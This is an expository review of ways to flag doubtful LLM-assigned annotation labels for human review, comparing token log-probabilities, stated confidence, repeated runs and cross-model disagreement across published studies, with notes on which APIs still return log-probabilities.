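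Stray probability on formatting tokens doesn't affect a margin in log-probabilities, because renormalising subtracts the same amount from every log-probability. This probably explains why the margin was better on average than the top token's probability at finding errors in a 2024 study by Farr and colleagues, who had three LLMs label texts for stance, ideology and news framing without any training examples. The area under the curve of errors found against items checked averaged 0.642 for the margin and 0.579 for the top token's probability, where random checking gives 0.50. With GPT-4o on ideology, the top token's probability scored 0.424, worse than random, and the margin scored 0.633. Farr and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often gave its label a low probability even on items that were easy according to the other scores. About a third of the labels were wrong, and at that error rate an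 area of 0.642 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.71, and 0.579 to about 0.62.

### Why an improbable label should be a disputed one

LLMs first learn by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. As Xie and colleagues explain, the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If people label a certain kind of sentence B1 six times out of ten, a well-trained model should give B1 a probability of about 0.6.

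Ideally, P(L) would equal the share of human raters who would choose L. The chance that a randomly chosen rater disputes the LLM's label would then be 1 − P(L), or 45% for both sentences in the table. Label log-probability would rank items by their chance of dispute as well as any measure could, so margin and entropy would add nothing. Margin and entropy can help only because real probabilities differ from the rater shares.

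Later stages of training are one cause of unreliable confidence. Developers usually finish a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Xie and colleagues argue that this keeps moving probability towards whichever output earns even slightly more reward, until that output has nearly all of it. They expect a similar effect from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, because it rewards widening the gap between the two rather than matching how often each occurs. They tested this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data in three ways. Ordinary training on correct answers cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised ROC-AUC from 0.806 to 0.879, while reinforcement learning and preference optimisation made the confidence less reliable. However, ordinary training needs correct answers, which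 a project without human labels doesn't have.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still rank labels usefully. The five models that Xie and colleagues tested without further training had average calibration errors between 0.111 and 0.256, but average ROC-AUCs between 0.749 and 0.810.

### Confident bias

The problem is more serious when a model consistently applies a category differently from the human raters, because its disputed labels can have probabilities as high as its undisputed ones. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) saw this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every allowed label instead of writing text. One of their 18 tasks was to rate the empathy in replies to people seeking support. Jev gave 78% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those matched the benchmark's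 labels, barely more than the 37.1% match rate for all its labels on the task. All 19 LLMs in the comparison also scored below the random baseline on this task, possibly because they apply a shared meaning of "empathy" that differs from the one intended in the annotators' instructions.

The same threshold worked well on other tasks. Among labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, accuracy was 97.5% for figurative language and 92.2% for features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected the confidence to be least trustworthy. So success on one task is weak evidence that the threshold will work on another. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the confidence on a small human-labelled sample for each concept before relying on it.

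### Labels written after a chain of reasoning

Many prompts ask the LLM to reason in writing before it gives a label, and newer models often do so unprompted. The probability of the label then answers a narrower question. If x is the item and r the reasoning, the number available is P(L | x, r), the probability of the label given that particular reasoning. The uncertainty that matters is

P(L | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(L | x, r), summed over all the reasoning the LLM might have written.

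Suppose 60% of an LLM's possible chains of reasoning conclude that a sentence is B1, and 40% conclude that it is B2. If the LLM then writes the label it reached with a probability of 0.99, the label's log-probability is about −0.01 either way, even though the LLM would choose B2 in four runs out of ten. Small differences between these log-probabilities mostly reflect how explicitly the conclusion was stated in the reasoning.

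Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much a short explanation before the judgment narrows the distributions. They rescaled ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computed the average standard deviation of the LLM's probabilities. When GPT-4o scored single answers on a nine-point scale, the explanation cut that figure from 0.103 to 0.039. When it chose the better of two answers, the figure fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so one option must get almost all of the probability. On the nine-point scale, a standard deviation of 0.039 can come from two neighbouring scores with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, so the top score's probability is not necessarily near 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, the standard deviation fell less on single answers, from 0.101 to 0.060.

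The explanation often didn't improve the judgments either. When Wang and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the LLM's probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one, scoring without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. But smaller models relied on the explanation when they had to choose directly between two answers, and one model's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it. A project that rates items one at a time can therefore often ask for the label alone and keep an informative log-probability, provided it checks that the labels don't get worse.

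### How well the scores find wrong answers

Most tests of token probabilities measure whether they predict errors, but differ in what counts as an error. Xie and colleagues used seven tasks with known correct answers. In four, the model chose from fixed labels, and the score was the renormalised label probability. In the other three, which covered arithmetic and trivia, the model wrote a free answer and then judged whether it was correct by answering "Yes" or "No", and the score was the probability of "Yes". Of the four label tasks, sorting news stories by topic is the closest to ordinary annotation. It also had the lowest ROC-AUC for four of the five models, with values from 0.683 to 0.809 across all five.

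Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested models on factual questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*. They computed the entropy over the 100 most probable candidates for the answer's first meaningful token and rescaled it so that 1 means certainty. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two collections, this measure had an average ROC-AUC of 0.820. Generating ten more answers and measuring how many meant the same thing reached 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The first-token measure's advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and collection, so it is fair to conclude that it did as well as generating more answers. Gabriel and Wang warn that it cannot catch falsehoods the model states with high probability.

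Evidence from factual questions may not apply to annotation. Cook and Song point out that a model answering factual questions is mostly uncertain because it lacks knowledge, whereas uncertainty in classification is more likely to come from an ambiguous task. Reading only the first token's probability is also riskier when labels start with the same token, as "B1" and "B2" can.

Kumar's invoices contain errors that arise before the model reads the text. If a scan is blurred, or text-recognition software has misread a digit, an LLM may copy the wrong digit with high probability. A comparable case in annotation would be a tweet about a picture that the human rater saw and the LLM did not. A classifier trained on fuller statistics than the mean log-probability, including the lowest value and the entropy at each step, raised ROC-AUC from 0.705 to 0.880, so the mean alone leaves out useful information.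 But a classifier that used only signals from the text-recognition software did just as well, with 0.896. Both classifiers were trained on 1,072 fields with known values, so neither is a suspicion score that needs no human labels.

Cook and Song's test is the closest to a typical labelling project. Eleven open-weight models sorted texts by topic, customer request, sentiment and whether evidence supports a claim, without reasoning first. Averaged over the nine larger models, the methods based on token probabilities had ROC-AUCs of roughly 0.74 to 0.77. The best combination of model and method, Qwen 3.5 9B with a mild correction for label length, reached 0.802.

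| Study | Items | Counted as correct | ROC-AUC, token probabilities | ROC-AUC, stated confidence or repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Song | Topic, request, sentiment, fact-checking | Benchmark labels | 0.74–0.77 | 0.57–0.66 |
| Farr and colleagues | Stance, ideology, framing | Benchmark labels from human annotators | about 0.71 (margin, converted) | about 0.58 (converted) |
| Xie and colleagues | Four label tasks, three with free answers | Correct answers | 0.75–0.81 | not tested |
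| Gabriel and Wang | Factual questions | Correct answers | 0.82 | 0.70 stated, 0.79 repeated |
| Kumar | Invoice fields | True field values | 0.71 | 0.69 stated, 0.74 repeated |

None of these studies tests whether the scores predict disagreement with an individual human rater. Testing against benchmark labels comes closer than testing against trivia answers, but a benchmark keeps only one label per item, so any differences between the people who produced it are lost. Wang and colleagues compared LLM judges with human preferences, but for one of their two data sets they computed accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons where the human judges were unanimous, which leaves out the items that people dispute. Ehara's CEFR experiment uses human ratings, with the label log-probability as the baseline for the embedding scores.

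The difference could be large. Suppose an LLM doing a two-label task is wrong on 25% of items by the benchmark's standard, and a suspicion score finds those errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.77. If the benchmark is replaced with one rater who disagrees with it on a random 20% of items, the score's ROC-AUC falls to about 0.63, because many disputes then come from the rater's disagreements with the benchmark, which the score cannot predict. Real raters disagree with a consensus more often on ambiguous items, so the drop will be smaller if the LLM's probabilities are also lower on those items.

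### Which services return log-probabilities

Log-probabilities have become harder to get since 2024. According to OpenAI's current official guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, developers using GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol must leave out the parameters that request them. Support was less consistent in the preceding generation. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got the log-probability of the written token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning switched off, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed. Computing a margin or an entropy, or renormalising, requires those alternatives. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list of log-probabilities after switching on structured output, which suits labelling because it forces replies into a fixed format.

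Google moved in the same direction. Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities as an official Gemini feature in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. In a 2026 post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why the two newest models returned no log-probabilities while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Google's official documentation is less definite. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the available parameters may differ by model. Support can also end in the middle of a project. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user running Gemini as a classifier reported that requests had worked until that day and then returned an error.

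An open-weight model may not return token probabilities when someone else hosts it. Ibrahim and Zaki used 19 LLMs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and got no usable token probabilities from any of the models. These included GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, the same kinds of open-weight model that Ehara used as judges, as well as Claude, GPT-5.6 and Gemini models. A project that wants token probabilities should send a few test requests with its exact prompt and output settings before labelling starts, and save the responses. Alternatively, it can run an open-weight model on its own hardware.

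### Computing the probabilities afterwards

Ehara's warning about unsaved log-probabilities holds for closed services that don't return them. With an open-weight model, they are easy to recover from the stored labels and prompts. An LLM computes a probability for each token given the text before it, whether or not it wrote that token. One can therefore append the stored label to its prompt, run the text through the model once, and read off the probability of each label token. Repeating this for the other five CEFR levels gives the full distribution, from which one can compute the margin and entropy. Cook and Song score every allowed label in much the same way.

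A recomputed probability matches the original only if the model version and all the text before the label are the same, including the system prompt and the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. If the LLM reasoned before answering, the original reasoning is needed too, since new reasoning could lead to a different label. Cook and Song note that even with fixed settings, different graphics processors can cause small numerical variations.

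If the LLM originally wrote its most probable label each time, the recomputed distribution should rank the stored label first for nearly every item. Frequent exceptions mean that the prompt or the model has changed. If the project instead drew labels at random according to their probabilities, some stored labels will not be the most probable ones, and those are good candidates for review. A different, open-weight model can score a closed model's labels, but the probabilities then belong to the second model, and a low value means only that the two models differ.

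## Does it help to ask the model how sure it is, or to ask it again?

Even when a service returns no token probabilities, a project can ask the LLM how confident it is in each label or have it label the same item several times. In most of the studies compared above, both methods were worse than token probabilities at finding wrong labels. The model, the prompt and whether the LLM reasons before it answers affect the size of that gap and sometimes reverse it.

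### Asking for a confidence figure

With the simplest prompt, the LLM gives a label and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply, such as "positive, 85%". With another, it gives the two most likely labels and a probability for each, and the first label's probability is used as the confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the two prompts on labeling film reviews, sorting questions by topic, and matching products with shopping queries. Asking for two guesses raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.661 to 0.689 for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and from 0.691 to 0.710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

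A project can also ask after labeling, by showing the LLM a text with its stored label and requesting the probability that the label is correct. Asking later makes little difference if the same LLM assigned the label. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open-weight LLMs their own answers back, and stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answers came from elsewhere, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Having one LLM rate its confidence in labels that a different LLM assigned is therefore risky.

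### Why the figures cluster

When asked how sure they are, LLMs use very little of the scale. On 872 sentences from film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence scores, all between 60% and 98%, and more than half were exactly 95%. Across all four data sets, the five most common scores made up an average of 92% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Letting the models reason first made little difference. A scale from 0 to 9 made the clustering worse, with most of the film-review scores at 8 or 9.

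The figures cluster because LLMs write some number tokens far more often than others. With randomness switched off, an LLM always writes the most probable digit, so a small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change the figure.

The resulting ties make it hard to limit a review list to the number of labels a team can check. In the film-review test, setting aside the 205 least confident labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Setting aside 345, the next possible cut-off, left the rest 98.7% accurate. A team with time to check 250 would have to pick the last 45 at random from 140 tied labels.

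Merdjanovska and colleagues break the ties by using the probabilities behind the digits. If P₁(d) is the probability of digit d in the tens place and P₂(d) its probability in the units place, the new figure is

confidence = Σ 10d × P₁(d) + Σ d × P₂(d), with both sums running over d from 0 to 9.

Two labels with a stated confidence of 95% can now get different scores, because each digit is replaced by an average of the possible digits, weighted by the probabilities the LLM gave them. For the first label, the tens digit might have a probability of 0.98 for 9 and 0.02 for 8, and the units digit 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 8. Its confidence becomes 89.8 + 5.3 = 95.1. For the second, the probabilities might be 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8, then 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0, which gives 87 + 4 = 91. A reviewer would check the second label first.

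The formula is approximate because services return units-digit probabilities only for the tens digit that the LLM wrote. If an LLM is equally likely to write 90 or 85, and writes 90, the formula gives 85 instead of 87.5.

With this method, Qwen3-32B's figures took at least 630 distinct values in each data set, compared with at most 12 before. Reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews meant setting aside 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but ROC-AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The staircase version of AUARC penalises ties, so part of the AUARC gain may come from fewer ties rather than a better order. The method also requires token probabilities, which some services don't return.

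### Stated confidence and agreement with human coders

These tests count a label as wrong if it differs from the benchmark's. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, directly measured agreement with human coders. Five LLMs and three trained coders applied 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", to 2,560 messages that teachers sent to an AI platform. A message could receive several codes. Across the five models, the human coding matched 66% of the codes that an LLM assigned with confidence of at least 0.9, and 29% of those assigned with confidence below 0.7.

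Stated confidence tracked agreement much better for some models than for others. For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement rose steadily from 17% in the lowest confidence bin to 83% at 0.9 or above. Overall, its agreement was 54 percentage points higher for high-confidence codes than for low-confidence ones, compared with 43 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37 for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, and its agreement rose from 27% to 64% in its top bin (0.8 to 0.9). Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely stated a confidence below 0.7. Its agreement was nearly flat between 0.5 and 0.9 and changed noticeably only for codes above 0.9.

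A threshold that suits one model can therefore be useless for another. Sending every code below 0.9 to a reviewer is reasonable for Claude Opus 4.8, but with GPT-4o it would send every code. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would add codes that are hardly more doubtful than those just above 0.8. A project that checks a fixed number of labels needs only their order, so it avoids part of this problem. It still can't merge two models' confidence scores into one list, because 0.85 is near the top of GPT-4o's range but in the part of Gemini 3.5 Flash's range where doubt hardly changes with the score.

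When items can have several labels, sorting by confidence also won't lead a reviewer to the labels an LLM missed, because the LLM gives a confidence only for the labels it assigns. GPT-4o gave no label to 40.7% of the messages, while the human coders left only 2.2% unlabeled.

### Choosing which tweets a person should check

The gain for a reviewer with a fixed budget can be large or close to nothing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested four LLMs on labelling tweets about 16 disasters. For six of the disasters, the LLMs decided whether each tweet was useful for humanitarian aid, and for the other ten they sorted tweets by the kind of information they contained. Each LLM then stated the probability that each of its labels was correct. A simulated reviewer corrected every mistake in the 20% of labels with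 the lowest stated probabilities, with ties at the cut-off broken at random.

GPT-4o labelled 76% of 500 tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu correctly, and the 100 checks raised that to 92%, so about 80 of the checked labels must have been wrong, compared with about 24 in a random hundred. For an earthquake in California, the checks raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 74% to 80%, which means about 30 of the checked labels were wrong, compared with about 26 in a random hundred. Choosing by confidence did worse than random checking in only one of the 64 combinations of model and disaster. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of Meta's models at the time, accuracy after checking was within two percentage points of the random result for 11 of the 16 disasters.

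The LLMs also picked the doubtful labels from lists of 25, 50 or 100 tweets, which takes far fewer calls. They often returned the wrong number of tweets or altered the identifiers. Shuffling a list also changed the selection, and Krippendorff's alpha between the selections was usually below 0.6. In the humanitarian-aid task, a majority vote over several shuffles of each 100-tweet list made GPT-4o's picks at least as good as its individual ratings for all six disasters. In the other task, the individual ratings were at least as good for every disaster.

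Dela Cruz and colleagues read some of the selected tweets and found that many contained several kinds of information, so more than one label fitted. Human raters may well disagree on such tweets too.

### What the figure adds to token probabilities

A model's stated confidence may be worth collecting even when a project already has token probabilities. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.74, and the log-probability of the answer did so with 0.76. The two measures performed similarly but carried different information. When the model was shown its own answer again and asked whether it was correct, log-probability predicted the model's verdict with a ROC-AUC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence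 raised this to 0.832. Among the wrong answers alone, log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject.

That increase concerns the model's later verdict on its answer, so it doesn't measure how many more errors a reviewer would find by combining the two signals. The verdict can also serve as a yes-or-no suspicion score. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. About a quarter of all its answers were wrong, so more than four in five of the answers it rejected were errors, but it failed to reject about two thirds of its errors.

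How token probability compares with stated confidence also depends on the prompt that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after different prompts. Token probability had an average ROC-AUC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, which is another reason to keep the original prompt when recomputing log-probabilities for stored labels.

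### Running the same item several times

Repeated runs don't require the LLM to state anything about its confidence. The consistency score of an item is the share of runs that give its most common label:

consistency = (runs that give the most common label) / (all runs).

A low consistency score makes a label suspect. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) introduced the score as a way to find doubtful GPT-4 labels when OpenAI's service did not yet return that model's token probabilities. GPT-4 labelled texts for 27 social science tasks at least five times each. About 85% of the labels were the same in every run, and their accuracy was 19.4% higher than the rest. GPT-4's mean accuracy was 86%, so by a rough calculation the inconsistent 15% of labels contained about 30% of the errors. Checking those labels would find about twice as many errors as checking the same number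 at random, but it would miss the other 70% of errors, which had a perfect consistency score.

Five runs give a very coarse score, which can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1 when there are two possible labels. If 8,500 of 10,000 labels score 1, a team that can check 2,000 has to pick the last 500 at random from those 8,500. A label can also score 1 by chance. If an LLM would give a certain label in 70% of runs, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five runs give it. On a rating scale, the score also ignores how far apart the answers are. Three runs at B1 and two at B2 score 0.6, and so do three at B1, one at A1 and one at C2.

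How often the label changes depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the LLM chooses each token. At 0 it takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

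Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining disagreement probably comes from small numerical differences in the computation, so a consistency score needs a temperature well above 0. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, which may explain some of the disagreement at both temperatures.

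The instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. Each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on about 30% of the questions, but on 28% it went against its own majority in more than a fifth of the runs. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised that to 90%, and reaching 95% took eleven runs. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so ordinary labelling tasks may need fewer runs. The experiment did not measure whether people agree with a judge's majority verdict.

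In theory, repeated runs should work better than log-probabilities when an LLM reasons before it answers, because each run contains new reasoning. Merdjanovska and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B fit this explanation. Costs in the table are multiples of the cost of asking for the label alone.

| Signal | ROC-AUC without reasoning | ROC-AUC with reasoning | Cost without reasoning | Cost with reasoning |
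|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label log-probability | 0.623 | 0.529 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four repeated runs | 0.573 | 0.622 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.659 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Two guesses with confidence | 0.689 | 0.682 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four runs | 0.678 | 0.688 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

With reasoning switched on, the label log-probability fell almost to chance, and repeated runs overtook it. Stated confidence did better than either and added few tokens to a reply that already contained a chain of reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, the ROC-AUC was 0.707 for stated confidence and 0.569 for repeated runs. Averaging the stated confidence over four runs helped a little more, but it took four runs instead of one. Asking once for two guesses did about as well as averaging.

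Merdjanovska and colleagues found that stated confidence beat the label log-probability even without reasoning, whereas two other studies (Cook and Song; Farr and colleagues) found the opposite. This may be partly because Merdjanovska and colleagues used the raw probability of the label without renormalising it over the allowed labels.

### Errors that come back every time

Asking an LLM again can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of answers and showed them each pair in both orders, so each position should have won about half the time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means the same verdicts each time. It also had the largest position bias, with one position winning 69% of the time.

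Changing the prompt between runs exposes some of these errors. Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias, and a labelling project can similarly change the order in which the prompt lists the allowed labels. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt for the two OpenAI judges without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Simply asking the LLMs again seems unlikely to reveal most of the disputes that Liu and colleagues recorded, because the LLMs usually repeat their answers. Four of the five LLMs coded the messages a second time, with randomness set as low as possible, and gave exactly the same set of codes for 71% to 99% of the messages. The five LLMs' sets exactly matched a human coder's for only 13.5% to 17.6% of the messages. An expert who didn't know the source preferred the LLMs' codes about as often as the humans', so many of the disputed codes may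 be defensible. A consistency score would still rank most of them among the labels least in need of review.

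## Do items on which several models differ also divide humans?

Running one LLM repeatedly can't expose a mistake it makes every time, but another LLM may not make that mistake. A project can measure cross-model disagreement by having several LLMs label the same texts under the same instructions, then send the items with the most disagreement to a reviewer. This helps only if people also tend to dispute the labels on those items.

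### Measuring a split

Suppose there are two possible labels, and let p be the share of models that chose the first. The item's Gini impurity is

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p).

This is the chance that two random draws from the panel of models, with the same model allowed twice, give different labels. With more than two labels, it is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of models that chose label k. The other common measure is the entropy of the votes, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. It has the same form as the entropy of one model's label probabilities, but uses vote shares across models instead.

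| Split of 13 models | Gini impurity | Entropy | Share of the other 12 models against a majority label | Share against a minority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10–3 | 0.355 | 0.779 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 7–6 | 0.497 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Gini impurity and entropy always rank items in the same order when there are two labels, but they can rank them differently when there are more. For example, six models have an impurity of 0.50 whether they split 3–3 or 4–1–1, but their entropy is 1.00 for 3–3 and 1.25 for 4–1–1. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the entropy by log₂ of the number of models, so that a score of 1 means every model gave a different label. Like the consistency score, both measures ignore how far apart the labels are on a rating scale.

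Impurity is calculated for a whole item, so a 10–3 split has an impurity of 0.355 whether the stored label came from one of the ten models or one of the three. The label is much more doubtful if it came from one of the three. The share of other models that chose a different label is therefore a better score for ranking one LLM's labels.

### The political science replication

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether models and people split on the same texts. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent or whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy, and drew 100 texts at random for each. Thirteen LLMs, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled all the texts. The three researchers, all PhD students, also labelled them, using the same written rules (the codebook) and without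 discussing difficult cases. They report results separately for the seven tasks where the humans' alpha was above 0.4 and the seven where it was below.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the three humans split | 135 of 700 | 260 of 700 |
| Mean impurity where humans were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Mean impurity where humans split | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| LLM agreement with one human where the other two agreed | about 0.89 | about 0.81 |
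| LLM agreement with one human where the other two differed | about 0.66 | about 0.65 |

The impurity is 0.14 when one of the 13 models disagrees with the rest, and 0.26 when two do. For the last two rows, the researchers set one human aside, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and compared each LLM with the one set aside. They repeated this for each of the other two humans.

Three people choosing between two labels can only split 2–1, so these figures convert roughly into dispute rates. In the more reliable tasks, an average LLM's label differed from a given human's on about 7% of the texts where the humans were unanimous and 45% of those where they split. In the less reliable tasks, the rates were about 10% and 45%. The texts that divided humans therefore accounted for about three fifths of the disputes in the more reliable tasks and nearly three quarters in the less reliable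 ones. Many of these disputes were unavoidable, since even a labeller that always sided with the majority would disagree with one of the three humans on every split text.

Split models and disputed labels are linked partly by arithmetic, because if 13 models split 7–6, six or seven of them differ from a human whichever label the human picks. But people also differ from one another on these texts, which is more informative. For two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who specialise in the subject and gave them the ten texts with the lowest impurity and the ten with the highest. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the low-impurity texts and 60% on the high-impurity texts. The LLMs agreed with the paper's three authors 96% of the time on the low-impurity texts and 58% on the high-impurity texts.

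The 165 crowd workers, each assigned one task, also labelled ten texts of each kind. The mean impurity of their labels was 0.24 on the texts that divided the LLMs least and 0.38 on those that divided them most. The workers' mean alpha with the authors across the 14 tasks was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the LLMs, so a panel of models may be a better guide than a crowd to careful readers' judgments.

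### Clearer rules and cheaper signals

If unclear rules cause some of the splits, better rules should reduce them. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for labeling whether advice to American leaders in Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. Alpha among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent LLMs reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. The authors had written the new rules and already knew the texts, which probably helped them agree. The crowd workers had no such advantage, but the impurity of their labels still fell from 0.42 to 0.29.

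He and colleagues used disagreement between models to choose cases for improving a codebook. Six LLMs sorted what tutors said to pupils into 30 categories. Two experts then spent about three hours each labelling 120 utterances on which the models disagreed and explaining their choices, and an LLM revised the codebook from their notes. The models' average accuracy against expert labels rose from 53.4% to 64.9%, compared with 57.8% using a codebook that the experts had refined over six months. All the revisions drew on cases where the models disagreed, so the experiment can't show how much better these cases were than random ones.

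Disagreement can also show which categories are unreliable before anyone has collected human labels. For each category, He et al. averaged the entropy of the utterances that received votes for it. With the original codebook, the ten categories with the highest averages had an F1 score of 0.295, and the ten with the lowest had 0.660. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) A project could use these averages to build a label-only baseline.

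Running one model repeatedly is a less dependable way to find texts that divide humans than comparing several models. In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided humans and 11% of the others. The figures were 31% and 13% for Llama 3.1-8B, and 6% and 1% for Qwen2.5-14B. For the other four models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Varying the prompt worked more often. Across 64 versions of the prompt, every model except Mistral 7B gave more varied labels on the texts that divided humans.

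The researchers tested six features of the texts, including rare words, hedging, negation and unclear pronouns, and found only that longer texts divided humans more. Whether a text is borderline seems to depend on the codebook's rule. For example, a polite "thank you" in a parliamentary speech is hard to label only if the codebook asks about emotive language and doesn't mention courtesies.

The replication's main limits are that it had only three coders, all of them authors with no training or practice round, and only 100 texts per task. The coders also reconstructed the codebooks from published articles with the help of GPT-5.5, so they may have introduced some of the ambiguity themselves. Checks against other people's labels mostly support the result. On sentences that four outside coders had labelled for nostalgia, mean impurity was 0.16 where those coders agreed and 0.30 where they didn't.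 In a second data set, with six original coders, the corresponding means were 0.28 and 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

### When all the models agree

When all the models choose the same label, the item has an impurity of 0 and goes to the bottom of the review list. Whether it belongs there depends on how often people dispute unanimous labels. Liu and colleagues had five LLMs code teachers' messages with a 72-item codebook and counted how often humans assigned the same code.

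| Number of models that assigned the code | Cases in which the human also assigned it |
|---|---|
| One | 12.2% |
| Two | 22.4% |
| Three | 31.4% |
| Four | 48.5% |
| All five | 63.0% |

Ranking codes by how many models chose them works well, but humans didn't assign 37% of the codes that all five models chose. A reviewer who checked only the codes on which the models disagreed would miss these. The reviewer would also miss the 32% of human-assigned codes that no model assigned, because there is no label to rank.

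The models in this study assigned codes more like one another's than like people's. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of codes by dividing the number of codes in common by the number that appear in either set. The overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 for pairs of models, and averaged 0.30 between models and humans and about 0.52 for pairs of humans. The models' shared habits produce disputes with human raters that a panel of models can't predict, though the blind expert's preferences suggest that these habits aren't necessarily mistakes.

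*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found the same pattern when three LLMs diagnosed the causes of pupils' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. On 100 items, kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models but only 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the human consensus. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.568 against that consensus, no better than the best single model.

When models get a test question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When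 two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers, so unanimous mistakes could become harder to catch as models improve.

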